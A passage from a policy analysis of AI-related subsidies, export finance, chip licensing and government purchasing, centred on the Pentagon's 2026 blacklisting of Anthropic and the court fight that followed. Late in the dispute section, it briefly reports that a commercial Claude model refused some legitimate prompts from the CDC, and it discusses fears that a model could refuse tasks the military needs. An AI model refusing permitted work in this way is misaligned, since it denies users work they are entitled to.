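States have mostly asked for investment and jobs in return for subsidies. Virginia's tax exemption, for example, required $150 million of investment and 50 jobs. A state could also ask operators to verify their customers or protect stored model weights. But if it asked for much more than its neighbours, companies could build elsewhere, so Congress is in a better position to set safety conditions.

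There is now pressure to remove tax breaks for data centres altogether. The libertarian Cato Institute's *CHIPS Act Tax Credit* reports that states have begun to pause or repeal data centre subsidies. Senator Ron Wyden has proposed new taxes on data centres and wants to exclude them from several federal tax breaks. Senator Josh Hawley's No Tax Breaks for Data Centers Act is a narrower version of the same idea.

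One of Wyden's targets is bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable profits at once instead of over several years. For the $600 million cluster, at a 21% tax rate, an immediate deduction saves $126 million in tax. Five equal yearly deductions, starting immediately, save the same total, but at an 8% annual return those savings are worth only about $109 million today. The tax break is worth the difference, about $17 million, or 3% of the cluster's cost. Removing it would raise some money but hardly change how many clusters companies build. It also wouldn't improve safety, because every operator would lose the tax break, however carefully it behaved.

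### Would companies have built the factories anyway?

The Cato Institute argues that most of the chip tax credit rewards companies for investments they had already planned. In early 2021, companies were spending about $7 billion a year to build factories for computers, electronics and electrical equipment. By the time the CHIPS Act became law in August 2022, they were spending $45 billion a year. Cato also cites a separate analysis of the grants, in which 65% of the money that could be matched to announcements went to projects that companies had announced before the Act became law.

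An announcement doesn't prove that a company would have built the factory without subsidies. GlobalFoundries reportedly waited for the act before submitting its construction plans. The Congressional Research Service also cites a 2026 working paper that found chip companies began hiring in June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill, because they expected subsidies. Cato replies that the credit excluded spending before the act became law, so companies expecting the credit should have waited to spend. That is a fair point about construction, but a company could still hire staff and buy land early to be ready.

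A subsidy's cost per extra dollar of investment depends heavily on how much of the subsidized investment would have happened anyway. With a 35% credit, the government pays 35 cents per extra dollar if none of the investment would have happened without the credit. If 65% would have happened anyway, only 35 cents of each subsidized dollar is extra, so the government pays $1 per extra dollar. If 90% would have happened anyway, it pays $3.50 per extra dollar.

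Officials awarding grants can consider whether a project needs help, although they can easily misjudge this. The tax credit goes to every company that qualifies, whether or not it needs the money. Congress first estimated the credit's cost at $24.3 billion over ten years. Official estimates now imply more than $70 billion, and Cato estimates that a permanent version would cost $125 billion to $325 billion over a decade. Cato wants the credit to end, but even its low estimate is more than three times the CHIPS Act's $39 billion for grants and loans.

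Unless Congress extends the deadline, companies must begin construction by 31 December 2026 to claim the credit, but they can take up to ten years to finish. Holland & Knight's *Section 48D Deadline Is Near* explains that a company can meet the deadline by starting significant physical work, such as pouring foundations, or by spending 5% of the final cost. If a company spends $1 billion on a $20 billion factory and the cost rises to $25 billion, it has spent only 4% and could lose the credit. The deadline gives companies a reason to start projects in a hurry, including some they may not need.

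An extension had support from both parties at the end of November, according to Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026), and Congress could attach it to the government funding bill due by 11 December.

### Subsidy races and faster AI

A country that pays companies to move there gives other countries a reason to pay them to stay. If Taiwan responded to a 35% American credit with one of its own, the factories might end up where they would have been without either, and both governments would have less money. *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies* (Aaronson, 2025) warns that governments also distort trade when they exclude foreign firms from subsidised computing. Most countries can't spend as much as rich ones, so competition over subsidies favours countries that already have large technology companies.

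A race to build chip factories has some value because it can increase the world's supply of chips and make shortages less likely. Tax competition between American states is less useful, since it mostly affects where in the country data centres are built.

Subsidies can also speed up the technology a government is trying to control. SK Hynix's planned factory in Indiana will make fast memory for AI processors, and TSMC's Arizona factory already makes parts of the processors. Cato calls the tax credit a "backdoor AI subsidy" and argues that it makes little sense for Congress to pay for AI chips while its members try to slow data centre construction.

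The two policies are compatible if the government worries mainly about where companies make chips. A factory in Arizona is less exposed to a war over Taiwan, and American officials can inspect it. If the government worries mainly about how fast AI improves, a chip made in Arizona is no safer than one made in Taiwan, and a subsidy that adds to total supply makes the problem worse. It could instead subsidise work that makes AI safer, such as security research or independent testing, and leave companies to pay for their own chip factories.

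## What do guarantees and public finance add?

A loan guarantee costs a government little unless the borrower defaults, but a project may not get built without one. A bank that won't lend against a data centre full of ageing chips may do so if the state promises to bear most of any loss. The United States now offers this kind of support to companies that sell AI systems abroad. It has also used access to its chips as a reward for foreign investment, most clearly with the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

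### The cost of a guarantee

Suppose a company borrows $1 billion for a data centre and a government guarantees 80% of the loan. There is a 10% chance that the company defaults before it repays anything. If it does, the lender recovers half the money by selling the building and the chips, which leaves a loss of $500 million. The government pays 80% of that loss, so its expected cost is

10% × 80% × $500 million = $40 million.

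A $40 million grant has the same expected cost as the guarantee but would pay for only 4% of the data centre. The guarantee cuts the lender's expected loss from $50 million to $10 million, so the lender can charge less interest or accept a borrower it would otherwise have refused. If the government charges a $40 million fee for the guarantee, it expects to break even. If it charges less, the difference is a subsidy.

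The lender's remaining 20% gives it a reason to check the project. In June, the US export credit agency offered to guarantee up to 90% of equipment loans for small and medium-sized American manufacturers (EXIM, 2026). At 90%, the expected public loss in the example rises to $45 million and the lender's falls to $5 million, so the lender has less reason to check the project.

### When borrowers default together

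Ten such loans have an expected public cost of $400 million, whether or not the defaults are connected. If the defaults are independent, the chance of four or more is about 1.3%, so a reserve of $1.2 billion will almost always be enough. But if all ten borrowers depend on the same AI boom and would fail together, the government has a 10% chance of a $4 billion bill.

Connected defaults also raise the expected cost, because ten lenders selling similar chips at once will get lower prices than one lender would. If they recover 20% instead of 50%, the government pays 80% of $800 million, or $640 million, on each defaulted loan. The expected cost per loan rises from $40 million to $64 million, and ten defaults cost $6.4 billion.

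Chips are poor collateral even in normal times. Yu (2026), in *The AI Race Beyond Chips*, notes that a data centre's building and electrical plant may last for decades, while its processors become obsolete much sooner. Suppose $600 million of the loan paid for chips that lose 35% of their value each year. After three years the chips would be worth about $165 million, but a borrower repaying that part of the loan evenly over ten years would still owe $420 million. Export controls make chips even worse collateral, because a lender that seizes them can't legally sell them to the highest bidder if that bidder is in China.

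### The 2025 dispute over a federal backstop

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested at a public event that the US government might "backstop" the financing of AI chips. She explained that a guarantee would lower the interest rate and let companies borrow more against the same equipment. By then OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Friar soon retracted the suggestion, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though he acknowledged discussing loan guarantees for American chip factories. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout and argued that if one leading developer failed, others would take its place.

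Supporters of a government backstop argue that private lenders ignore benefits to the rest of the country, such as a lead over China, and so lend too little. Opponents object that shareholders would keep the profits while taxpayers covered the losses. Cheap credit would also favour companies already large enough to get a guarantee, and lenders would check borrowers' plans less carefully.

Sacks's argument works better if one company fails through bad management than if demand for AI disappoints, since OpenAI's rivals and suppliers would then be in trouble too. But a guarantee would also cost the most in that case. If OpenAI borrowed half of the $1.4 trillion with an 80% guarantee, and lenders recovered half after a default, the public would lose $280 billion.

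Public spending is easier to justify when it pays for something that would remain useful if an AI company failed. In July 2026, the Trump administration approved a $3.26 billion loan for roughly 100 electricity transmission projects in Texas (Patteson, 2026, *Trump finalizes $3 billion loan to upgrade Texas grid*). Data-centre demand was the main reason for the loan, but other customers can also use the lines.

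A government can also create a backstop by accident. Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, mentions reports that Washington will name Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic as national champions. Lenders might reasonably conclude that the government would rescue these companies, and so lend to them more cheaply even though they had paid no guarantee fee.

### The American AI Exports Program

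Export finance applies the same tools to customers abroad. *Agency Approves ExportAI Initiative in Trump Tech Dominance Push* (Caldwell, 2026) traces the initiative to an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025. The order's purpose was to sell complete AI systems, so that a foreign government could buy chips, cloud services and models together instead of from several countries.

The Commerce Department took applications from April to June 2026. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) required each group of companies to be led by an American company and to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications. Open-weight models from developers in countries such as China were ineligible. A foreign company could provide most of the hardware, or the models,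 only in exceptional cases and only for customers in its home country.

At least 51% of the hardware's value was supposed to come from the United States, but the department could make exceptions. It may need to, because TSMC still makes many of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan.

Groups submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce approved 33 packages on 16 November. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 lead companies for these packages, because several companies lead more than one group. US commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign buyers, and the companies get faster export-licence reviews and priority referrals for federal finance. Approval guarantees neither a licence nor a loan, and no buyer has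 to choose an approved package. Since 30 November, companies have been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering all five layers.

Most of the financing would come from the Export-Import Bank (EXIM), whose board approved a scheme for AI exports on 21 May. The Next Web's *Trump administration moves to underwrite US AI exports* puts the bank's unused lending capacity at more than $100 billion. The bank offers loan guarantees, insurance and direct loans, and it will count some foreign components towards the amount it can finance. In the bank's example, counting them raises that amount by over $80 million, or about a third. The US International Development Finance Corporation can add equity investments and political risk insurance, mainly in poorer countries.

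When EXIM (2026) launched the scheme, it spoke of "potentially billions in financing". EXIM's current description of the scheme sets out the terms but includes no completed loans, so the clearest result so far is a list of approved sellers.

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against approving deals that the industry would pursue anyway. The Export-Import Bank's purpose supports their point, since it should finance exports when private lenders can't or won't do so on acceptable terms (Congressional Research Service, *Export-Import Bank of the United States*). Microsoft doesn't need public help to sell cloud services to a rich country, but a guarantee can do much more when the obstacle is the buyer's credit.

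In Kenya, for example, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned a $1 billion data centre, but the project stalled over the power supply and over guaranteed payments for its capacity. Yu contrasts it with a campus of three data centres in Indonesia, for which lenders provided the equivalent of $378 million in rupiah. The operator didn't have to repay dollars from local earnings, so a fall in the rupiah was less dangerous. African institutions hold more than $2 trillion of their own capital, according to a figure Yu cites, so guarantees could attract local lenders as well as foreign ones.

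Buyers also need to know that the lender will still be able to lend. EXIM's authority to make new loans lapsed for five months in 2015, and the bank then lacked enough board members to approve deals above $10 million until May 2019.

### How China finances exports

China has long offered equipment, construction and credit together. China Development Bank gave Huawei's customers a credit line of $10 billion in 2004 and raised it to $30 billion in 2009. In 2019 Kenya arranged about $170 million of cheap Chinese credit for a project at Konza, a planned technology city, where Huawei would build a data centre. The buyer dealt with one supplier and didn't have to find a separate bank. The American programme tries to offer something similar.

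These examples involve telephone networks and ordinary data centres, so they don't show that China could finance AI clusters on the same scale. China is short of advanced chips at home, and credit won't help a foreign buyer if Huawei has no chips to deliver.

### The United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates had plenty of money, so Washington rewarded it with access to chips rather than finance. A framework agreed in May 2025 paired Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with Emirati investment in Stargate data centres in the United States. According to press reports, the proposal would let the country import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

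On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department moved the UAE into Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of close US allies. The Emirati government and approved companies could then buy AI chips without a separate licence for each order. Yu emphasises that Commerce tied this change to investment in American AI infrastructure. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into such infrastructure, joining other investors in buying the American operator Aligned Data Centers at a valuation of about $40 billion.

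Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a licence requirement for the UAE. Holland & Knight note an exception for transactions that involve only preapproved entities. Companies such as G42 may notice little difference despite the apparent reversal, because the July change had also favoured approved buyers. An Emirati company without approval has to apply for a licence, despite the country's favoured status.

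Deliveries are much harder to establish than promises. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had brought the equivalent of 21,500 A100s into the country, or about 6,800 H100s by total processing performance (TPP). It had licences for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s, and in the same month Commerce authorised up to 35,000 GB300-class chips for G42. Later shipments have presumably raised the total, but licences and announced gigawatts don't show by how much.

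Qatar's deal of 23 November 2026 is also an authorisation, allowing up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Qatar's national AI company may have 100,000 of them, and American companies would operate the other 200,000 in Qatari data centres. Washington keeps more influence over how those 200,000 are used, because it can give orders directly to the American operators.

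### Licence risk in loans

Banks now have to consider whether a borrower will get its licences. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) warns lenders that licensing can delay a project, remove customers and reduce the value of the collateral. The November rule on rented computing makes a borrower's customer list especially important.

Suppose an operator earns $250 million a year and spends $50 million on running costs, which leaves $200 million to cover debt payments of $150 million. A Chinese company provides 30% of the revenue, or $75 million. If the Bureau refuses a licence to serve that company and the operator can't replace the revenue, it has only $125 million left for debt payments and falls $25 million short each year.

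A lender can protect itself by withholding the loan until the licence arrives, or by making the operator keep enough cash to cover the shortfall. Dechert also advises lenders to obtain information about changes in a data centre's customers, ownership and use. A borrower that needs no licence when it signs the loan may need one two years later because it has taken on a Chinese customer.

The change comes as banks are starting to lend against chips in Asia. In *Banks chase risky chip loans*, Chuang and Liu report a $3.1 billion loan to the Indonesian data-centre operator Zankore, which wants another $6 billion to expand its capacity tenfold. In November, the Bureau extended its licence requirement to five countries, including Indonesia. Unless a borrower there is exempt through an American parent company, its bank may be financing a data centre that never receives its chips.

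If the US government guarantees such a loan, it takes on the risk created by its own decisions. In the first example, a refusal that caused a default would cost the government $400 million. That might improperly pressure licensing officials to approve an unsafe customer. But it would also make the government's promise of access more believable, because the government would lose money by breaking it.

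### Can allies get a binding promise of access?

Few allies can avoid the problem by building their own frontier models. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that the cost of the leading models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, a country trying to keep up would need 8 to 43 times its original budget after three years. They recommend negotiated guarantees of access, along with open-weight models and shared regional computing.

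A simple promise from Washington would give allies little assurance. The Bureau can revoke a licence without notice, a new president can abandon an old agreement, and the June 2026 order cut off allied customers from Anthropic's best models in one evening. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) describes a State Department programme to speed up trade with allies, but faster trade doesn't oblige the United States to keep supplying them in a dispute.

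Congress could require notice and published reasons before the government suspends an ally's access. The law would almost certainly include an emergency exception, which officials could apply too broadly. Compensation would discourage that. If the United States had to pay $20 million for each day of interruption, an 18-day suspension like the one in June would cost $360 million. The government would probably still suspend access over a serious danger, but it would be more hesitant to do so over a minor jailbreak. The money would need to be in an account that Washington doesn't control, since a government willing to break its promise on access might also refuse to pay.

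Allies are safer with chips on their own territory, though they still depend on the supplier for repairs and software. For a hosted model, the developer could store a copy of the weights in a secure data centre in the allied country, under an agreement that lets the ally keep running that version after a cutoff. The ally would not get later improvements, and every extra copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

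Some allies can make a promise to them more binding because they have something to withhold if it is broken. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, and the Emirates has money that American data centre companies want. Kenya has much less bargaining power and would have to rely on compensation or an arrangement with other countries.

One model for such an arrangement is the reserve of low-enriched uranium that the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps in Kazakhstan for member states that lose their normal supply for political reasons. Uranium can be stored for decades, but stockpiled AI chips would lose most of their value within a few years. Countries could instead share a working data centre and agree that its ordinary customers would give up capacity to any member whose supplier cut it off. They would still need new chips every few years, so the arrangement would give them time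 to find another supplier but wouldn't make them independent.

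## How much can a government do as a buyer?

A government can choose its own suppliers more freely than it can regulate other people's, but it buys only a small share of the world's AI. Its influence therefore depends on whether other buyers have to follow its choices. In 2026 the US Defense Department blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of its models. Anthropic's contract with the department was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company estimated that it could lose several billion dollars because the government also told other companies to stop using its products. Chinese officials have gone further, according to press reports, by telling private technology companies which chips to avoid.

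### Requirements, preferences and exclusions

A government can write a requirement into a contract, such as a security test or a ban on training models with official data. The requirement applies only to what the government buys, but other customers get the same protection if it is cheaper for the supplier to sell everyone one product. A second chip design can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a chipmaker that adds a security feature for the government may well put it in every chip. A separate version of a model costs far less. For example, Anthropic offers national security agencies Claude Gov, which has looser usage rules than its commercial Claude models.

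A preference gives some suppliers an advantage, such as extra points in a tender. It changes the wider market if the additional sales pay for a factory or product that private customers then use.

A government can exclude a supplier from its own purchases, and the exclusion reaches further if contractors have to drop the supplier too. A 2018 US law known as the Huawei ban forbids federal contractors from using certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, even in work unrelated to the government. Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) points out that the first order against Anthropic's business partners resembled this ban. Unlike the ban, which Congress passed, the order began as a social media post.

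### The dispute over two military uses

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

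The department objected that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over military operations. That is a reasonable position for a buyer, and the department could have bought from someone else. Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a "supply chain risk", or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

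Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then ordered the designation and barred every military contractor, supplier and partner from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in a March ruling that, under this ban, a company that used Claude for its customer-service chatbot could not have stayed a defence contractor.

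Several agencies cut off access within hours. The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo that described an unacceptable national security threat. Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating the contract, wrote the memo. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

### How a designation reaches contractors

Hegseth used two laws. Section 3252 of the defence code covers national security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons. Section 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chains, covers a much wider range of his department's technology purchases, including services with embedded software, according to A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues*. An analysis on the legal site Lawfare found only one publicly reported earlier use of these powers, in September 2025.

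| Measure | Whom it affects | Outcome by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| President's order | All federal agencies | California court blocked most agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to business partners | Anyone who does business with the military | California court found it unlawful |
| Section 3252 designation | Suppliers of national security systems | California court found it unlawful |
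| Section 4713 designation | Defense Department contractors | Still in force |

Section 4713 lets the department tell a contractor to exclude Anthropic as a subcontractor, or treat a company that relies on Anthropic as unfit for future contracts. Contractors must also make reasonable inquiries about whether they use the banned product in their government work. A contractor has three business days to report any use it finds and ten to submit a plan for addressing it, but can ask for a waiver (Mayer Brown, March 2026). In July, Mayer Brown (2026) reported that agencies were directing contractors to comply.

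Suppose a company writes logistics software for the Army and billing software for hospitals. It can use Claude for the hospital work under either law, but whether it can do so for the Army work is less clear. Wiley Rein's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write military software. But the reporting rules under section 4713 cover products used during contract performance, so a cautious company would stop using Claude for the Army work.

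It might also drop Claude for the hospitals, because using separate tools for separate customers costs money. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor for a Food and Drug Administration contract unrelated to defence. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic because they were worried about the orders.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges under the two laws go to different courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the orders and the section 3252 designation on 26 March. A week later, the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing for federal agencies, restored Anthropic's products. On 27 August Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond first. She stressed that the department remained free to choose another supplier.

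The appeals court in Washington refused in April to suspend the section 4713 designation and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)).

The judges disagreed mainly about whether openly stated restrictions can count as a supply chain risk. Section 3252 refers to an adversary who may "sabotage" or "subvert" a system, and Lin read this as covering secret attacks. Section 4713 also includes the words "otherwise manipulate". The Washington majority took these to cover any control over how a product works, whatever the motive, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented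 because she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

The technical evidence supports part of each side's case. Anthropic can't see, change or switch off a Claude model once the military has installed it, so the fear of a remote shutdown during a battle was unfounded. But training affects what a model refuses. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The department tests each new model before using it, which should reveal most refusals but can't cover every situation. These facts justify careful testing and perhaps a change of supplier, but they don't explain why the department needed to blacklist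 the company. A second Lawfare article argued that ordinary purchasing powers were enough to end the relationship.

The majority's reading could also apply to many other companies, since most AI developers train their models to refuse some requests. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes a July statement in which OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. If the statement is accurate, the department accepted similar limits from a rival.

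Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the court would agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The designation applies in the meantime.

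### How much money was at stake?

The 2025 agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years. Anthropic's stated run rate, which projects recent revenue over a full year, was more than $47 billion in May 2026. The contract therefore came to about

$100 million ÷ $47 billion ≈ 0.2%

of the company's revenue. Losing it would hardly have mattered.

Anthropic estimated in court that the full set of orders would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even $2 billion would be 20 times the contract's yearly value and about 4% of Anthropic's revenue run rate. Anthropic was trying to win a lawsuit when it gave this estimate, but the government submitted nothing to rebut it.

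The narrower designation seems to have done much less damage. By Anthropic's own figures, its run rate more than tripled between February and May. On 19 November, while the section 4713 designation was in force, it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The California court had blocked the broader orders by then, so this growth doesn't show that Anthropic could easily have survived them.

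### What China tells its buyers

China's government can influence far more of its market because officials also give instructions to private companies. Few of those instructions are public, so it is hard to know how strict they are.

Since January 2026, a notice from China's State Council has given domestic products a 20% price allowance when they compete with foreign ones for government purchases. If a Chinese server costs 120 and a foreign one costs 100, officials treat the Chinese server as if it cost 96. A Chinese supplier can therefore charge up to 25% more without losing on price. The notice covers government bodies but not companies such as Alibaba. In July 2025, China's internet regulator publicly summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security "backdoors" in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied building any.

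The Chinese government instructions with the greatest effect are known only from press reports based on unnamed sources. Bloomberg reported in August 2025 that officials had urged companies to avoid Nvidia's H20 chip, especially for government work. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told ByteDance, Alibaba and others to stop buying another Nvidia chip designed for China. In November Reuters reported that new data centres with any state funding had to use Chinese chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide case by case on projects further along. In January 2026 Reuters reported that officials had told companies to buy Nvidia's H200 only when necessary.

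In December 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted to make its own chips. His claim fits the press reports but doesn't prove that Beijing had issued an order.

Sales figures are better evidence that something was holding buyers back. In one quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold at most 2.5% of the H20s it had hoped to sell. The 600,000 H200s in storage in Hong Kong a year later are further evidence of this, since high prices in mainland China show that buyers wanted them.

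The benefit to Chinese chipmakers is harder to measure. Cambricon, one of Huawei's smaller competitors, had revenue of 2.9 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, up from about 65 million a year earlier. Most of the reported instructions came later, and Washington had stopped H20 sales in April, so American export controls probably explain part of the increase. Guaranteed buyers help a chipmaker raise money and improve its software, but they don't solve the shortage of chipmaking machines.

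This policy leaves AI developers with worse tools. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips after official encouragement, failed because of technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia chips for training. DeepSeek was still trying to use Huawei chips for inference, which is less demanding. A government that wants to support domestic chips while hindering developers less could therefore begin with inference.

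### Preference rules in the United States and Europe

In April 2025 the White House budget office set general terms for buying AI, telling US federal agencies to favour American products and avoid depending on a single supplier. A supplier can't use non-public government data to train its commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. In December 2025 the office added contract terms for language models, based on President Trump's order that the models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

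Compliance with the rule on data is fairly easy to define, because a supplier either trained on the data or didn't. Neutrality is much vaguer, so officials could use it against a company whose views they dislike.

Hegseth's January 2026 policy required "any lawful use" wording in every Defense Department contract for AI services. In March the GSA proposed similar terms for civilian purchases. Such terms prevent suppliers from adding their own limits, which leaves the law as the main restraint on the government. A Senate bill would instead use purchasing to make large AI suppliers to the Pentagon report incidents.

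European governments worry more about dependence on American suppliers. In October 2025 the European Commission published a scoring system for a cloud tender worth up to €180 million over six years. It rates bidders on eight aspects of "sovereignty". The supply chain counts for 20% of the score, and exposure to foreign law for 10%. The Commission's planned Cloud and AI Development Act is meant to set a common EU policy for public purchases of cloud services. In March 2025 nearly 100 European companies and organisations asked for a formal requirement to buy European.

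The tender is worth about €30 million a year. Synergy Research Group put the European cloud market at €61 billion in 2024, so the tender can't do much for European providers unless many other public buyers use the same criteria. Officials also have to decide what counts as European. A French company may run American software on Nvidia chips, and a Microsoft data centre in Frankfurt may employ only Germans. Scoring each aspect separately handles this better than a test of nationality. Buying on these scores can reduce the risk of a sudden cutoff like the one in June 2026, but a European supplier's model isn't necessarily safer to use.

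### Paying for a chip that doesn't exist yet

In an advance market commitment, a buyer promises to pay for a product before anyone has made it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion in this way for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries, under a scheme that began in 2009. Manufacturers received $7 per dose at first, and in return had to keep supplying the vaccine for no more than $3.50. The World Bank guaranteed the pledges, so manufacturers didn't have to rely on each donor's future budget.

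A government could do the same for an AI chip with built-in security features. The chip might report its approximate location and resist tampering, for example. Most buyers wouldn't pay extra for features that mainly protect other people, so chipmakers have little reason to develop them.

The government doesn't have to buy the chips itself. It can pay the chipmaker a top-up for each one that any customer buys. Leaving interest aside, a chipmaker will invest if

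chance of success × number of chips × (top-up − extra cost per chip) ≥ development cost.

Suppose development costs $500 million and has a 50% chance of success, each chip costs $200 more to make, and the government promises to support 500,000 chips. The top-up must be at least $2,200, because

0.5 × 500,000 × ($2,200 − $200) = $500 million.

The government pays $1.1 billion if the chip succeeds and nothing if it fails. Buying half a million chips outright at $30,000 each would cost another $15 billion.

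The quantity also determines how many companies will try. If two chipmakers invest and both succeed, they have to share the 500,000 chips. Allowing for the chance of failure, each can expect to sell only 187,500, so the top-up has to rise to about $2,870. The government's maximum payment rises to $1.43 billion, and the chance that at least one chip succeeds rises from 50% to 75% if the two projects are independent.

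The hardest part is writing the specification. If the contract requires only "location reporting", a chipmaker could collect the money for software that a smuggler can remove. A better contract would name an independent laboratory to test the chip and specify how long it must withstand attack by a skilled team with a fixed budget. It would also need to set a minimum speed relative to the company's best ordinary chip at the time of delivery, because a fixed speed chosen today would be out of date within three years. But if the requirements are too strict, nobody will try to meet them.

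Foreign customers may not want such a chip. When the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, it cited American proposals to put tracking in exported chips. The specification could rule out remote shutdown and let customers' own experts inspect the design, though this probably wouldn't persuade Beijing.

The vaccine scheme also suggests that such a promise has limits. Suitable vaccines were already close to approval, so the money mainly helped manufacturers build capacity. Nvidia already has software that can report a processor's location, and making that feature hard to defeat is a similarly well-defined task. A promise to buy a "safe" AI model would be much harder to write, because there is no agreed test for one.

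### The limits of public demand

The US government spends a little over $100 billion a year on IT, most of it to keep existing systems running. OpenAI alone plans to spend more than that on computing. By late 2025 it had committed $1.4 trillion, an average of $175 billion a year over eight years.

Agencies sometimes pay very little for AI. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1. Companies accept such prices because they hope for later contracts and the reputation that comes with official use. Withholding such a small payment gives a government little leverage, but it can use the companies' hopes to obtain better security or more testing.

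Public buyers matter more where they are the main customers, as with classified systems. They can also set a standard that private buyers copy. A hospital without its own AI experts might ask for the same security tests as the Defense Department does, which would give developers a reason to pass them even if they never sold to the military.

Purchasing can also weaken safety. Anthropic based its two restrictions on its judgement of what Claude could do reliably, and the government blacklisted the company after it defended them publicly. Another developer might decide to write weaker limits, or to keep quiet about its models' faults during a negotiation. Trade associations told the California court that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process.

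Contract requirements are less open to this kind of abuse if the government publishes them in advance and applies them to every supplier. Excluding a supplier requires stronger safeguards, including notice, a chance to reply and a decision by someone who didn't negotiate the contract. Section 3252 already required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work. Lin found no evidence that he had considered any, and Hegseth's letters to six congressional committees didn't discuss them.

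## Where does the comparison with trade controls fail?

The comparison fits chips well, because chip licences are trade controls. It fits rented computing power less well and model weights hardly at all. Restricting any good raises its price for the excluded buyers, and smugglers can profit from the difference. Other suppliers must also join the restriction, or those buyers will go to them instead. The longest test of such restrictions against a rival power was CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which the United States and its allies limited technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994.

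### How CoCom worked

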